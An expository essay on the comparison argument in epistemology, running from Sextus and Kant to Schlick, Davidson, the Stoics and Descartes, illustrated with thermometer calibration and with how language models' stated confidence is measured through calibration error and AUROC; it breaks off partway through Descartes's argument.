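# Whether a Mind or Model Can Check Its Own Representations Without Comparing Them with the World

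## The problem and the terms it needs

A representation is a state or object that stands for something and can be wrong about it. Beliefs, perceptions, maps, instrument readings and a language model's answers are all representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that a belief that today is sunny is true or false depending on whether today is sunny. A major concern of theories of representation is how a state can misrepresent at all. A *representer* is any system, human, animal or machine, that has such states.

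A mind or model that doubts one of its representations seems able to check it only against other representations. Ancient sceptics concluded from this that truth cannot be established, and their reasoning is called the *comparison argument*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) quotes a version in which the mind is like someone who has seen a portrait of Socrates but never Socrates, and so cannot judge the likeness. Other philosophers replied that true representations carry a recognisable mark, such as clarity or vividness. Psychologists and computer scientists have since studied part of the question experimentally, by measuring how well people and language models judge their own answers.

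### One thermometer in a sealed room

A person sits in a sealed room with a thermometer and a flask of ice, and wants to know how warm the room is. The thermometer reads 22 °C, but the true temperature is 19 °C. The factory printed the scale three degrees off on every thermometer in the batch, including this one. The person does not know this and cannot feel the difference between 19 and 22 degrees. The representer is the person together with the thermometer. The representation is the reading, along with the belief the person forms from it.

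Inspecting an instrument closely can reveal some of its faults. *Maintenance, Validation, and Recalibration of Liquid-in-Glass Thermometers* (Cross, Miller and colleagues, 2009), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends scanning the glass under a magnifier while turning it. This can expose a break in the liquid column, a chip of glass in the bore or a worn scale. Other faults can't be seen this way. An expanded bulb makes the thermometer read low, and the guide's test for that is an ice bath. A neat, evenly spaced scale set three degrees too low on the stem looks just like a good one.

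The person can also read the thermometer again. A second reading may catch a misreading, and twenty more will show how much the readings vary, but none of them will reveal the printing fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes precision, the closeness of repeated results to one another, from accuracy, their closeness to the true value. Twenty readings between 21.9 and 22.1 are very precise, but the printing fault makes them inaccurate by about three degrees.

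Suppose the person has a second thermometer from the same faulty batch. If one had a broken column, the two readings would differ and the person would know something was wrong. But both read 22 because they have the same misprint. This is a *shared error*, a mistake that appears in two checks because of a common cause.

The person can also make a prediction. At 22 degrees an ice cube left on the table should melt, and it does, but it would also melt at 19 degrees or at 5. The prediction would have been informative only if it had failed. If the ice cube had sat unchanged for hours, that would have shown that the room was nowhere near 22 degrees or that the lump was not ice.

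The ice is better used to measure the thermometer's error. A well-packed mixture of ice and water settles at 0 °C, and NIST's *Ice Melting Point Validation Method for Digital Data Logging Thermometers* treats this temperature as a standard that anyone can make in a cup. A thermometer's Celsius reading in the mixture is therefore its error at that point. The thermometer in the sealed room reads 3 °C, so its error is six times the half degree that NIST tolerates in instruments that monitor vaccine storage.

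### Internal checks and two senses of external comparison

An *internal check* is a test that uses only the representer's own states. It may rely on a felt mark of truth, on consistency, on repetition or on a failed expectation. Inspecting the instrument, rereading it and comparing it with its twin from the drawer all stay within a single system that has a single source of error. The melting ice cube is a borderline case. The failed expectation counts as internal because the person is comparing an expectation with a perception, and both are the person's own states. But the result also depends partly on the world, since the ice melts or stays frozen regardless of what the factory printed.

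*External comparison in the modest sense* checks a representation against information whose errors are independent of its own. The ice bath does this, since no printing fault can change the melting point of water. So does a thermometer that works on a different principle. *Measurement in Science* gives an example from Allan Franklin and colleagues, who considered using a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated. The test looks circular because the thermometer itself relies on the expansion of mercury. They answered that the experimenter can first calibrate the mercury thermometer against a constant-volume gas thermometer, whose operation does not depend on the law being tested.

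*External comparison in the strict sense* would mean comparing a representation with the thing itself, with no other representation in between. The ice bath does not achieve this, because the person still reads a number off a scale and relies on beliefs about the melting point and the cleanness of the water. Steam shows this dependence more clearly. NIST's *Mercury Thermometer Alternatives* offers the steam above boiling water as another reference point, but warns that its temperature varies with elevation and air pressure. At 1,524 metres, under otherwise standard conditions, it is 94.89 °C. Someone there who expected 100 °C would wrongly conclude that an accurate thermometer was off by about five degrees. To avoid this mistake, they would need figures for the elevation and the air pressure, which are two more representations.

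So a modest comparison is still between representations, but the second can go wrong only in different ways from the first. One of the main disputes over the comparison argument is whether that is enough or whether checking a representation requires a strict comparison.

### Finding an error and confirming a truth

A place has only one temperature at a time. If two thermometers side by side read 22 and 19, at least one is wrong, and a person can tell this without knowing the true temperature. Matching readings would not show that either thermometer is right, because both could be wrong by the same amount.

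Agreement between two instruments is stronger evidence that they are right when they are less likely to share an error. Suppose that one thermometer in ten is faulty, and that a faulty one is off by any of ten amounts, all equally likely. Two thermometers from unrelated makers agree. The probability that both are sound is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the probability that both are faulty and off by the same amount is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. The chance that they are right, given that they agree, is therefore 0.81 / 0.811, or 99.9 percent. Now suppose instead that one batch in ten is bad, that all the thermometers in a bad batch are off by the same amount, and that both thermometers come from one batch. They will agree whether the batch is good or bad, so the chance that they are right stays at 90 percent.

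Detecting an error is also easier than locating it. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of course slides on Hasok Chang's history of thermometry, reproduces a comparison of thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water. All three read 0 at the freezing point and 100 at the boiling point, but they disagree in between. When mercury reads 50, alcohol reads 44 and water reads 26. At most one of them can be right, and the readings don't show which. The slides cite the physicist Pierre Duhem for the general difficulty that a failed prediction counts against a whole group of assumptions without showing which to give up.

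In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault worked on this problem without any thermometer he could assume was correct. He tested whether thermometers of one type still agreed when he varied their construction. At high temperatures, two mercury thermometers could disagree by over 5 °C if their makers had used different glass, while air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3 °C of one another. Granados Mateo points out in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that this showed air thermometers were more consistent, but did not prove that they gave the true temperature. Regnault's test could rule out a type of thermometer, but a type that passed might still have been wrong in a way shared by all its versions.

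### True, justified, shown to be true

Three questions about a representation are easy to confuse: whether it is true, whether its owner is justified in holding it, and whether its owner can show that it is true.

The belief that the room is at 22 °C is false, and would be false even if everyone held it. The person may still be justified in believing it, because the thermometer looks sound, its readings are steady, and nothing has given them reason to doubt it. That is enough on many accounts of justification, though not on one that requires the method to actually be reliable. Conversely, someone with a broken thermometer stuck at 19 would have a true belief about this room, but only by luck.

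Showing that a belief is true goes beyond being justified in holding it. Lecture notes from UC Davis draw on the philosopher William Alston's distinction between being justified, which is a condition a person is in, and justifying a belief, which is something a person does. According to the notes, people would not know very much if knowing something always required justifying it. Someone who glances at a good thermometer and puts on a jumper can know that it is cold without having shown this to anyone.

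The comparison argument bears most directly on whether anyone can show that a representation is true. It takes another premise to conclude that nobody is justified in holding the representation, and even then the representation could be true.

### Calibration and discrimination

One of NIST's methods for verifying a thermometer is to check its past calibration records. These give a good statistical measure of reliability, but they don't directly show that the thermometer is working correctly now. Similarly, when a person says "I am 90 percent sure", no single outcome shows whether 90 was the right figure, but a record of many such statements can.

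*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers at that confidence level that are right. Suppose Ann gives 100 answers, each at 90 percent confidence, and 70 are right. She is overconfident by 20 points. Ben also gets 70 right, but states 70 percent confidence every time. He is perfectly calibrated, but his confidence is useless for deciding which of his answers to trust, because it is the same for right and wrong ones. His confidence lacks *discrimination*, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a constant forecaster to make the same point about language models.

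A third person, Cleo, says 90 percent for 60 of her answers and gets 54 of them right. She says 40 percent for the other 40 and gets 16 right. A fourth, Dan, divides his answers into the same two groups, with the same number right in each, but says 99 percent where Cleo says 90 and 80 percent where she says 40. All four people get 70 answers out of 100 right.

| | Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
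|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% throughout | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 70% throughout | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Cleo | 90% or 40% | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Dan | 99% or 80% | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.22 |

Calibration error (short for *expected calibration error*) is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better.

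Dan's fault is easy to repair. Anyone who has marked enough of his answers can tell him to say 90 when he feels like saying 99, and 40 when he feels like saying 80, and his confidence ratings will then be as good as Cleo's. Relabelling can't help Ben, because he gives every answer the same rating.

### Language models and their confidence

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train a large network of numerical operations on a lot of text until it is good at predicting what comes next, and usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats.

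Those numbers are the *token probabilities*. Multiplying them gives the probability of a whole answer. Long answers would always score low, so researchers often take the nth root of the product, where n is the number of tokens. Three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and a length-adjusted score of 0.71. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that this is the only confidence signal a model has by construction. But it applies to a wording rather than a claim, so "Lima" and "The capital is Lima" split the probability between them even though they are equally true.

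*Activations* are the intermediate numbers that the network computes as it turns the input text into token probabilities. Users do not see them, but researchers with access to the model can read them and look for patterns that track whether an answer is right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such patterns exist and that the models' stated confidence does not follow them closely.

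A model *states its confidence* when, on request, it writes something like "I am 80 percent sure". Prompting alone is enough to obtain such statements, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) did with 15 leading models in *ConfidenceBench*. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), which argues for a rival kind of model, stresses that the statement is itself generated text, and adds that a language model has learned how people express confidence and not how often they are right when they do. This description of the mechanism is correct, but only a comparison with marked answers can show whether the number carries information about the answer. The result for stated confidence need not hold for token probabilities, since a model can be well calibrated in either one and badly calibrated in the other.

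The difference between Dan's fault and Ben's appears in real models. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured the stated confidence of four models and found calibration errors between 0.16 and 0.27. Rescaling the stated confidence against questions with known answers reduced the errors to between 0.005 and 0.032. It could not raise the AUROC, which was little better than chance at 0.53 to 0.60. Even the improvement in calibration depended on an answer key, so it involved an external comparison in the modest sense.

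## The argument that no one can compare a representation with its object

### The portrait of Socrates

The portrait example comes from the second book of *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* (at about sections 72 to 75) by Sextus Empiricus, a physician and sceptic who probably lived in the second or third century CE. Sextus was arguing against philosophers who trusted the senses because they thought that what happens in the senses resembles the things that cause it. He replied that the intellect has access only to what happens in the senses, so it cannot tell whether this resembles its causes, just as a viewer who knows Socrates only from a portrait cannot tell whether the portrait resembles him.

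Sextus gave another argument that the intellect never meets the things themselves. He wrote in *Against the Logicians* that people grasp everything through some effect on themselves, never directly. Vicent (2024) quotes his examples in *Sobre los sentidos de la expresión “objetos exteriores” en Sexto Empírico*. Someone who tastes honey feels sweetness and supposes that the honey itself is sweet, and someone who goes near a fire feels heat and infers that the fire is hot. Sextus concluded that all outside objects are hidden and therefore unknowable. Vicent thinks this conclusion is inescapable for anyone who separates sensations from objects and holds that people perceive objects only through sensations.

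Sextus used the same reasoning against the Epicureans, who held that every appearance is true. In their physics, bodies constantly give off thin films of atoms, and an appearance shows exactly the film that reaches the perceiver. A square tower looks round from far away because the film loses its corners on the way. The eye registers the film correctly, and the perceiver's mistake is the opinion that the tower itself is round. Sextus asked how an Epicurean could tell an appearance that matches a solid body from one that comes from a stray film, as when Orestes saw the Furies. An Epicurean can't use appearances to decide, because they are what is in question, and can't use opinions either, because the Epicureans relied on appearances to confirm them.

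The portrait example assumes that Socrates existed. The comparison argument requires doubt only about what external objects are like, not about whether they exist. Diego Machuca, in a chapter of Marchand and Verde's *Épicurisme et Scepticisme* (2013), notes that most specialists think the ancient sceptics limited their doubt in this way. But he sides with Gail Fine, who argued that Sextus also suspended judgement about whether external objects exist.

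### Kant's unknown witness

Immanuel Kant's version appears in the *Jäsche Logic*, a handbook that Gottlob Benjamin Jäsche compiled for him. It starts from the premise that truth consists in the agreement of a cognition with its object. A cognition here is a judgement, such as that the tower is square. But a person can compare the object with the cognition only by cognizing the object, and so ends up comparing one cognition of it with another. The handbook likens this to a man who makes a statement in court and calls a witness whom nobody knows. The witness tries to establish his own credibility by saying that the man who called him is honest.

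Alberto Vanzo, in *Kant, Skepticism, and the Comparison Argument*, traces the witness to an article by Johann Heinrich Samuel Formey in the French *Encyclopédie*, Kant's most likely source. He warns that the handbook is not a very reliable guide to Kant's mature thought, but adds that a transcript of lectures from just after the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) contains the argument in the same terms. He sets it out in five steps, which run roughly as follows:

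1. Truth is the agreement of a cognition with its object.
2. To establish whether a cognition agrees with its object, one has to compare the two.
3. No one can compare a cognition with its object.
4. So no one can establish which cognitions agree with their objects.
5. So no one can establish which cognitions are true.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but one of them, that establishing agreement requires comparison, is not in Kant's text. Vanzo adds it because the inference would fail without it.

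The text offers several reasons for saying that comparison is impossible. One is that "the object is outside me, the cognition in me". Vanzo finds this unenlightening because it does not explain why things in different places can't be known to agree. He finds a clearer reason in the story of the witness. To check a judgement, a person consults other judgements about the same object, any of which may come from a dream, a hallucination or an illusion. If there is no better reason to trust them than to trust the original judgement, their agreement with it gives no further reason to trust it.

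Vanzo reads the argument as applying only to judgements that depend on experience. A person can prove that all humans are animals by analysing the meaning of "human", without comparing anything with an object. But the judgement that a particular tower is square needs support from the senses, and the argument puts that support in doubt.

### What philosophers have concluded from it

Vanzo lists Gottlob Frege, John Dewey, Nelson Goodman and Laurence BonJour among the many others who advanced the argument. They did not all use it for the same purpose. John Locke asked a similar question about ideas and things.

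Vanzo takes Sextus to have accepted the conclusion and to have held that people can't tell true judgements from false ones. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sextus distinguished his own school, the Pyrrhonists, from sceptics who assert that no one can discover the truth. A Pyrrhonist opposes each argument with an equally convincing one, suspends judgement and keeps investigating. A Pyrrhonist can therefore use the comparison argument to counter confidence in the senses without believing its conclusion.

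Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, rejected the conclusion and attributed it to a mistaken definition of truth. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he argued that people have no access to a concept-free reality with which they could compare their concepts. He proposed that a true statement is one that people would be justified in accepting under ideal conditions. On this view, a statement's truth does not depend on whether it matches something beyond all possible inquiry.

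William Alston, in *A Realist Conception of Truth* (1996), objected to this kind of argument by distinguishing what makes a belief true from how people find out whether it is true. The belief that the lake has frozen is true if the lake has frozen. Anyone with good evidence that the lake has frozen therefore has good evidence that the belief is true, and does not also need to compare the belief with the ice. The objection defends the definition of truth as agreement and casts doubt on the premise that establishing agreement always requires a comparison. A sceptic can still ask whether the evidence about the lake is good, but that question arises under every definition of truth, including Putnam's.

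Douglas McDermid also criticized the argument against correspondence, but he accepted a weaker point, quoted by Vanzo, that the idea of correspondence gives inquirers no rules of action. That is right, though it doesn't count against correspondence as a definition. A winning lottery ticket is correctly defined as one with the number drawn, even though this definition doesn't help anyone choose a ticket.

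George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century Irish philosopher, traced the problem to a different assumption, that objects exist independently of minds. He held that people can't compare their ideas with such objects. If minds in some way produce the things people perceive, then people have immediate access to those things and the problem doesn't arise.

### Which premise Kant rejected

Many scholars have grouped Kant with the opponents of correspondence. Ernst Cassirer, a German philosopher of the early twentieth century, thought that Kant explained what an actual object is by means of true judgements. If so, explaining truth as agreement with actual objects would be circular. Vanzo (2008), in *A Correspondence Theory of Objects?*, answers that Kant connected true experience with certain laws of the mind but did not define truth by them. In the same way, if all philosophers and nobody else wore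 red hats, a red hat would be a sure sign of a philosopher but would not explain what a philosopher is. In his paper on the comparison argument, Vanzo counts at least eleven sentences from 1781 onwards in which Kant stated that truth is agreement with the object. Nearly all the passages that seem to reject this definition date from earlier decades.

Vanzo concludes that Kant, like Berkeley, drew an idealist conclusion from the argument. For Kant, the argument works only against those who take objects in space and time to be *things in themselves*, as they are apart from any relation to human minds. The senses show only how an object affects a perceiver. Nobody can infer from this what the object is like in itself, so if tables and towers were things in themselves, nobody could know them. Kant held instead that tables and towers depend on how human minds order what the senses deliver. On this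 view, people can compare a judgement with its object, so the argument's premise that they cannot is false.

Idealism does not by itself show which judgements are true. Even if objects depend on the mind, people still dream and misperceive, as Kant admitted, so they still need a way to tell a tower from a dream of one.

### Kant's test for telling truth from dream

Kant denied that there could be a single test for all truths. As Sher reconstructs his reasoning in *Lessons on Truth from Kant*, a general test would have to apply to every cognition regardless of its object, but whether a cognition is true depends on its object. Kant compared someone who asks for such a test, and someone who tries to supply it, to one man milking a he-goat while another holds a sieve underneath. Sher also quotes Simon Blackburn's more recent version of the point, that finding out whether penguins waddle has little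 in common with finding out whether snow is white.

If this reasoning is sound, no feature that every kind of cognition could have in common, whatever its subject, can be a sufficient mark of truth. It leaves room for advice such as "look for information with independent errors", since following that advice means doing something different for penguins and for snow. It also leaves room for tests limited to one kind of judgement. Vanzo finds such a test in Kant for judgements about things in space and time. A person is justified in accepting a judgement that meets three conditions:

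1. It rests on what the senses deliver.
2. It does not imply that there are objects outside time, without extension or without parts.
3. It describes an event that one can infer, by the law that every change has a cause, from events in other judgements that meet the first two conditions.

Suppose a man wakes up convinced that hail broke his window in the night. He remembers the noise and the flying glass as clearly as any real event. Kant wrote in the *Prolegomena* (1783) that such representations have the same quality in truth and in dream, and that the difference lies in how they connect under rules. The man should therefore look for the effects of a broken window. His judgement fits into the chain of causes and effects if there is glass on the floor and a draught in the room, but he was dreaming if the pane is whole and nobody has replaced it.

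The test shows what a person may reasonably believe, but a false judgement can pass it. The person in the sealed room lights a stove, reads the thermometer and judges that the room has warmed to 22 °C. This judgement rests on sight, concerns an ordinary object and describes an event with a known cause, but it is wrong by three degrees. Vanzo notes that Kant's full account includes further considerations, such as agreement with the laws of nature and with other people's judgements. Some of these could expose the misprint, as the ice bath did, but only if the person thinks to apply them.

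The third condition makes coherence part of the test, but Vanzo thinks Kant rejected coherence alone as a test of judgements about the world. A defender of coherence could say that a court needs no independent reason to trust each witness, because the agreement of many witnesses is itself a reason to trust them all. Vanzo supports his reading with Kant's opinion of Christian Wolff, the leading German philosopher of the previous generation. Kant regarded Wolff's philosophy as a model of systematic order, yet found it full of false principles, wrong definitions and bad proofs.

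Vanzo argues that for Kant, Wolff's main fault, more than his bad proofs, was trying to establish claims about objects that no experience could support. Perfect proofs from one such claim to another would not have helped. This is Vanzo's reply to the objection that a system with bad proofs isn't really coherent. Agreement among claims supports them only if there is some independent reason to believe at least some of them. Similarly, the mathematics of agreeing witnesses shows that their agreement is weak evidence when a witness would say the same thing whether or not it was true.

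### Schlick's cathedral and Davidson's skin

The logical empiricists, a group of scientifically minded philosophers in Vienna and Berlin, disagreed in the 1930s about whether truth is a matter of coherence among sentences. Otto Neurath held that people can compare sentences only with other sentences, never with experiences or the world. Carl Hempel defended this position in *On the Logical Positivists' Theory of Truth* (1935). Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle, replied in *Facts and Propositions* (1935) with the example of a traveller who reads in a guidebook that a certain cathedral has two spires. He argued that the traveller compares the sentence with the cathedral by going there and looking.

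One could object that the traveller compares the guidebook only with the judgement "I see two spires", which could also be false. Schlick anticipated this objection. He replied that looking, however one analyses it, differs from opening another book, and that this difference was all he meant by comparing a sentence with a fact.

Each side was right about one sense of comparison. The traveller does not make a strict comparison, because seeing the spires is itself a representation and can mislead in fog or from a bad angle. But the traveller does make a modest one, because if the guidebook's author confused two cathedrals, that mistake would not affect what the traveller sees. A second guidebook copied from the first would repeat the mistake. Neurath's claim that people compare sentences only with sentences leaves out this difference between the traveller and the second guidebook.

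Schlick also objected, in *On the Foundation of Knowledge* (1934), that if coherence were enough for truth, a well-made fairy tale would be as true as a historical report. Hempel answered that the true system of sentences is the one that fits the observation reports that scientists of our culture actually accept. This excludes the fairy tale, but only by relying on a fact about which reports scientists accept. Hempel can't replace that fact with a sentence saying that they accept those reports, because a fairy tale could contain the same sentence.

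Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, revived the argument in *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983). He wrote that people can't get outside their skins to find out what is causing the events inside them. He added a dilemma about anything, such as a sensation, that might inform the mind about the world. If it merely causes a belief, it is not a reason for the belief. If it delivers information, the information may be false. He concluded that only another belief can be a reason for holding a belief.

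On this view, seeing the cathedral's spires causes the traveller's belief but does not justify it. The traveller can still have a good reason for the belief, because it arose in daylight at fifty metres and people know that eyesight is dependable in those conditions. Davidson could accept this, because the traveller's knowledge about eyesight consists of more beliefs. His view allows people to test one belief against another that has a different origin.

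Davidson also rejected scepticism. He argued that most of a person's beliefs must be true, because an interpreter can work out what the beliefs are about only by finding what regularly causes them. If sunshine regularly caused the beliefs a person expressed with the word "rain", those beliefs would be about sunshine. If the argument succeeds, it shows that a person's beliefs cannot nearly all be false, but it does not identify which ones are. The person in the sealed room could be right about the stove, the ice and thousands of other things and still be wrong about the temperature.

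### Does "only by cognizing it" mean "not at all"?

The decisive step in Kant's version is the inference that a person can't compare an object with a cognition because they can do so only by cognizing the object. As it stands, this doesn't follow, just as needing a ladder to reach a shelf doesn't mean that a person can't reach it. Vanzo points out that cognizing an object seems to be required for comparing it with anything, since nobody could compare a cognition with an object they knew nothing about. Sextus's argument about honey has the same weakness. If people perceive honey only through its taste and other effects on them, it doesn't follow that they perceive only the effects.

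The step looks stronger than it is because "compare" can have either the strict or the modest sense. Strict comparison is impossible for any being, not just humans, because judging two things to be alike requires representing both. But on this reading, the argument's other main premise, that establishing agreement requires comparison, is no longer plausible. It would require people to judge an object without having any cognition of it, and nobody who asks whether a thermometer is accurate is asking for that.

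If "compare" has the modest sense, establishing agreement plausibly requires comparison, at least for judgements like the thermometer reading. But such comparisons are possible, and the ice bath is one of them. The argument needs a single sense of "compare" that makes both premises true, and neither of these senses does.

A sceptic can repair the argument by replacing the claim about comparison with the premise that no information about an object is better supported than the judgement it is meant to test. Vanzo's general statement of the argument contains a premise of this kind, supported by the claim that all knowledge of reality is fallible. But fallible information can still be more or less well supported. A doctor's diagnosis and a fortune-teller's can both be wrong, but the doctor's is better evidence.

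The witness in the story is useless because the court knows nothing about him except that he praises the man who called him. If the court learned that he was a stranger to that man, and that he had described the stolen watch before anyone showed it to him, his evidence would count, even though he could still be lying. Every check looks worthless in the story because the only example is a witness the court has no independent reason to trust.

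### One representation at a time, or all at once

The sceptic replies by asking about the credentials. The court relied on records and other witnesses, any of which may be mistaken. So it matters how many representations are in doubt at once.

The argument has little force when a person doubts one representation and holds others fixed. To test the thermometer, the person assumes that ice melts at 0 °C. To test whether the lump in the flask is pure ice, the person can instead assume that salt can be tasted in water. No belief is permanently exempt from testing. Neurath compared this practice to sailors rebuilding their ship on the open sea, who can never take it apart in dry dock but can replace any plank as long as they stand on others.

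A person may be able to check any one representation against others, but that does not mean they can check all of them at once. The argument is strongest when every representation is in doubt together, because none is left to serve as an independent check. Modern scepticism adds a scenario in which all the representations are wrong for the same reason. Machuca sets out a common form of it. If someone knows that they are sitting at a computer, they also know that they are not a brain in a vat being fed false experiences. Their sensory evidence fits either case, so they don't know that they are not such a brain, and therefore they don't know that they are sitting at a computer. Machuca notes that Sextus has no argument of this form.

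For a brain in a vat, the thermometer, the ice and the memory of learning about melting points all have the same source. Checking the thermometer against the ice would therefore reveal nothing about a real room, whatever the result. Every representation shares the error, so a modest comparison can't expose it. Kant's test couldn't expose it either if the false experiences always obeyed the law of cause and effect. His defence is his idealism, which holds that objects in space have no further reality behind orderly experience, so a judgement about them has no such reality to miss. Someone who believes in mind-independent objects can't use that defence, and has to admit that any attempt to show that the senses are reliable will at some point rely on them, which is the problem of circular support.

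Universal doubt also creates a problem for the sceptic. Sextus supported his argument with claims about honey, fire and the way objects affect the senses, which people learned by tasting, touching and looking. Someone who doubts every representation at once must doubt these claims too, and then has no grounds for saying that the mind is aware only of its own sensations. A Pyrrhonist can avoid this problem by borrowing the claims from opponents who already accept them, but that option isn't open to a sceptic who believes the conclusion and offers the claims as reasons for it.

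## Clarity and distinctness as marks of truth

The comparison argument would lose its force if true representations carried a sign of their truth that their owners could recognise. People could then tell that a judgement was true by inspecting it, without comparing it with its object or consulting another witness. Greek philosophers from about 300 BCE called such a standard a criterion of truth. Tigani, in *Criterion of truth and common beliefs*, points out that the Greek word had previously meant a courthouse, where people argue on both sides and may still dispute the verdict. The philosophers modelled their criterion on the builder's ruler instead. A builder can see whether a wall is straight by laying a ruler against it, and needs no argument. Sextus repeated their thought that people who take trouble over rulers and balances should not neglect the criterion "in us", which they use to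 test those tools.

### An impression that could not be false

The Stoics claimed to have found this criterion. On their account, a person perceiving something first receives an impression, such as that there is a horse in the yard, and then assents to it or withholds assent. They held that some impressions are *cognitive*, and that people who assent only to these never go wrong. Michael Frede, in *Clear and Distinct Impressions*, describes cognitive impressions as a firm basis for knowledge provided by nature, since by their nature they cannot be false.

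Shogry's *Creating a Mind Fit for Truth* sets out the three conditions in the standard Stoic definition of a cognitive impression. The impression comes from what is so, it takes its shape from that very thing, as wax does from a seal, and it is of a kind that could not have come from what is not so.

An impression can be true without being cognitive. Shogry gives the example of a student who thinks it is Saturday and reads in the Saturday timetable that the train comes at 12:15. It is actually Friday, when the train is due at 11:45, but today it is running half an hour late and will arrive at 12:15. The student's belief about when to catch the train is true only because the delay happens to offset the mistake about the day, so it does not meet the second condition.

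The Stoics seem to have added the third condition under pressure from Arcesilaus, a sceptic who led Plato's Academy. Cicero, in *Academic Questions*, a dialogue from the first century BCE, imagines how the exchange went. Arcesilaus asked what would happen if a true impression could be just like a false one. Zeno saw that in that case nobody could grasp anything, and he made it part of the definition that this could not happen. Arcesilaus accepted the new definition and set out to show that no impression met it. The Academics' argument, as Cicero states it, has four premises:

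1. Some impressions are false.
2. Nobody grasps anything through a false impression.
3. If two impressions do not differ, it cannot be that one of them gives a grasp of its object and the other does not.
4. Every true impression from the senses has a counterpart that does not differ from it and gives no grasp of anything.

It follows that nobody grasps anything through the senses. The Stoics accepted every premise except the claim about counterparts, and Cicero wrote that the whole dispute was about that claim.

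### Twins, eggs and seals

The Academics supported the claim with cases of close resemblance, such as someone who sees Publius Servilius and takes him for his twin, Quintus. Cicero argued that if a false impression of Quintus can look just like a true one, the viewer has no mark by which to be sure of recognising anyone else either.

Lucullus, who defends the Stoic position in the dialogue, replied that no two things are exactly alike and that practice reveals the differences. The Servilius twins' family could tell them apart even though strangers confused them, and poultry farmers on Delos could tell by looking at an egg which hen had laid it. He added that a wise person who has not learned to tell two things apart will withhold assent. Cicero answered that it does not matter whether two things differ if the viewer cannot tell them apart. He asked who could distinguish a hundred statues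 of Alexander that the sculptor Lysippus had cast from the same bronze, or a hundred impressions of one ring in the same wax.

Shogry works out the Stoic reply in more detail. Suppose someone secretly swaps one egg for another. An amateur's impressions of the two eggs are the same, so neither is cognitive. A trained farmer notices that the first egg is slightly more oblong, so the farmer's impression of it could not have come from the second.

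This is a good answer to the claim that one confusion makes everything doubtful, since a person who mixes up twins need not mix up a horse and a hen. But the farmer now has to know that he has the skill, and he can't learn that by looking at the egg, because a farmer who overrates his own eye could feel just as sure. He could find out by having someone pencil the hen's name on the underside of each egg and counting how often he is right. That would be an external comparison in the modest sense, but it would measure the farmer's record, not reveal a mark in any single impression. Moreover, in the translation that Shogry quotes, the farmers could only "usually" tell which hen had laid an egg. When they were wrong and did not notice, a false impression convinced them as much as a true one.

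The Academics also appealed to dreams and madness. Lucullus said that such visions lack the clarity of waking perception, as people recognise afterwards. When the poet Ennius woke from a dream, he wrote only that Homer had *seemed* to stand before him. Cicero replied that the question was how the dream appeared to Ennius while he was having it. In Euripides' play, Hercules killed his own sons, as sure that they were his enemy's as he would have been if they really were. Cicero was right to insist on the time of the judgement, because a mark that people can recognise only after they have woken or recovered can't help them decide whether to assent.

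Scholars disagree about what the Stoics thought the mark was. On one reading, every cognitive impression has a degree of clarity and detail that no other impression has, and its owner can notice this. On another, which Shogry defends, cognitive impressions differ from others in how they come about. All of them are clear, but some impressions that arise in the wrong way are equally clear. A careful person therefore also considers the circumstances, and Sextus lists five that the Stoics thought had to be in order: the sense organ, the object, the place, the manner and the mind. If a snake puts its head out of a hole and withdraws it, and then a head appears again, a wise person who knows little about snakes will judge only that there is an animal in the hole, not that it is the same snake.

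That is sensible advice, but following it requires people to judge their own circumstances and skills, which they can also get wrong. All five could seem in order to the person reading the misprinted thermometer.

### Descartes's rule and how God secures it

In the seventeenth century, René Descartes looked for the mark of truth in the intellect. In the *Principles of Philosophy* (part I, section 45), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes’ Epistemology* (1997), he called a perception *clear* when it is "present and accessible to the attentive mind". It is *distinct* if it is also so sharply separated from all other perceptions that it contains only what is clear. Descartes gave the example of pain in the next section. Someone with a bad toothache perceives the pain very clearly but usually mixes it up with an obscure judgement that something resembling the pain is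 in the tooth, so the perception is clear but not distinct.

Descartes introduces the truth rule in the Third Meditation. He had found that he could not doubt his own existence while thinking about it. When he asked what made him so certain, he found only a clear and distinct perception of what he was asserting. This would not be enough to make him certain if something he perceived so clearly and distinctly could ever be false. So he proposed, provisionally, that "whatever I perceive very clearly and distinctly is true".

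He then raised a doubt about the rule. A powerful creator could have given him a mind that goes wrong even about what seems most evident, such as that two and three make five. While he attended to the sum he could not help believing it. When he turned away from it and thought about his possible creator, he had to admit that his conviction might be worthless. To remove this doubt, he argued roughly as follows:

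1. He has an idea of a perfect God.
2. A cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect, and only God contains enough to have caused this idea. So God exists.
3. Deception always depends on some defect, so a perfect God is not a deceiver.
4. People nevertheless make mistakes. They do so when they assent to something they do not perceive clearly and distinctly, which is a misuse of their free will and their own fault.
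5. People cannot help assenting to what they do perceive clearly and distinctly. If such a judgement were false, the fault would lie with God, who made their minds that way.
6. So whatever people perceive clearly and distinctly is true.

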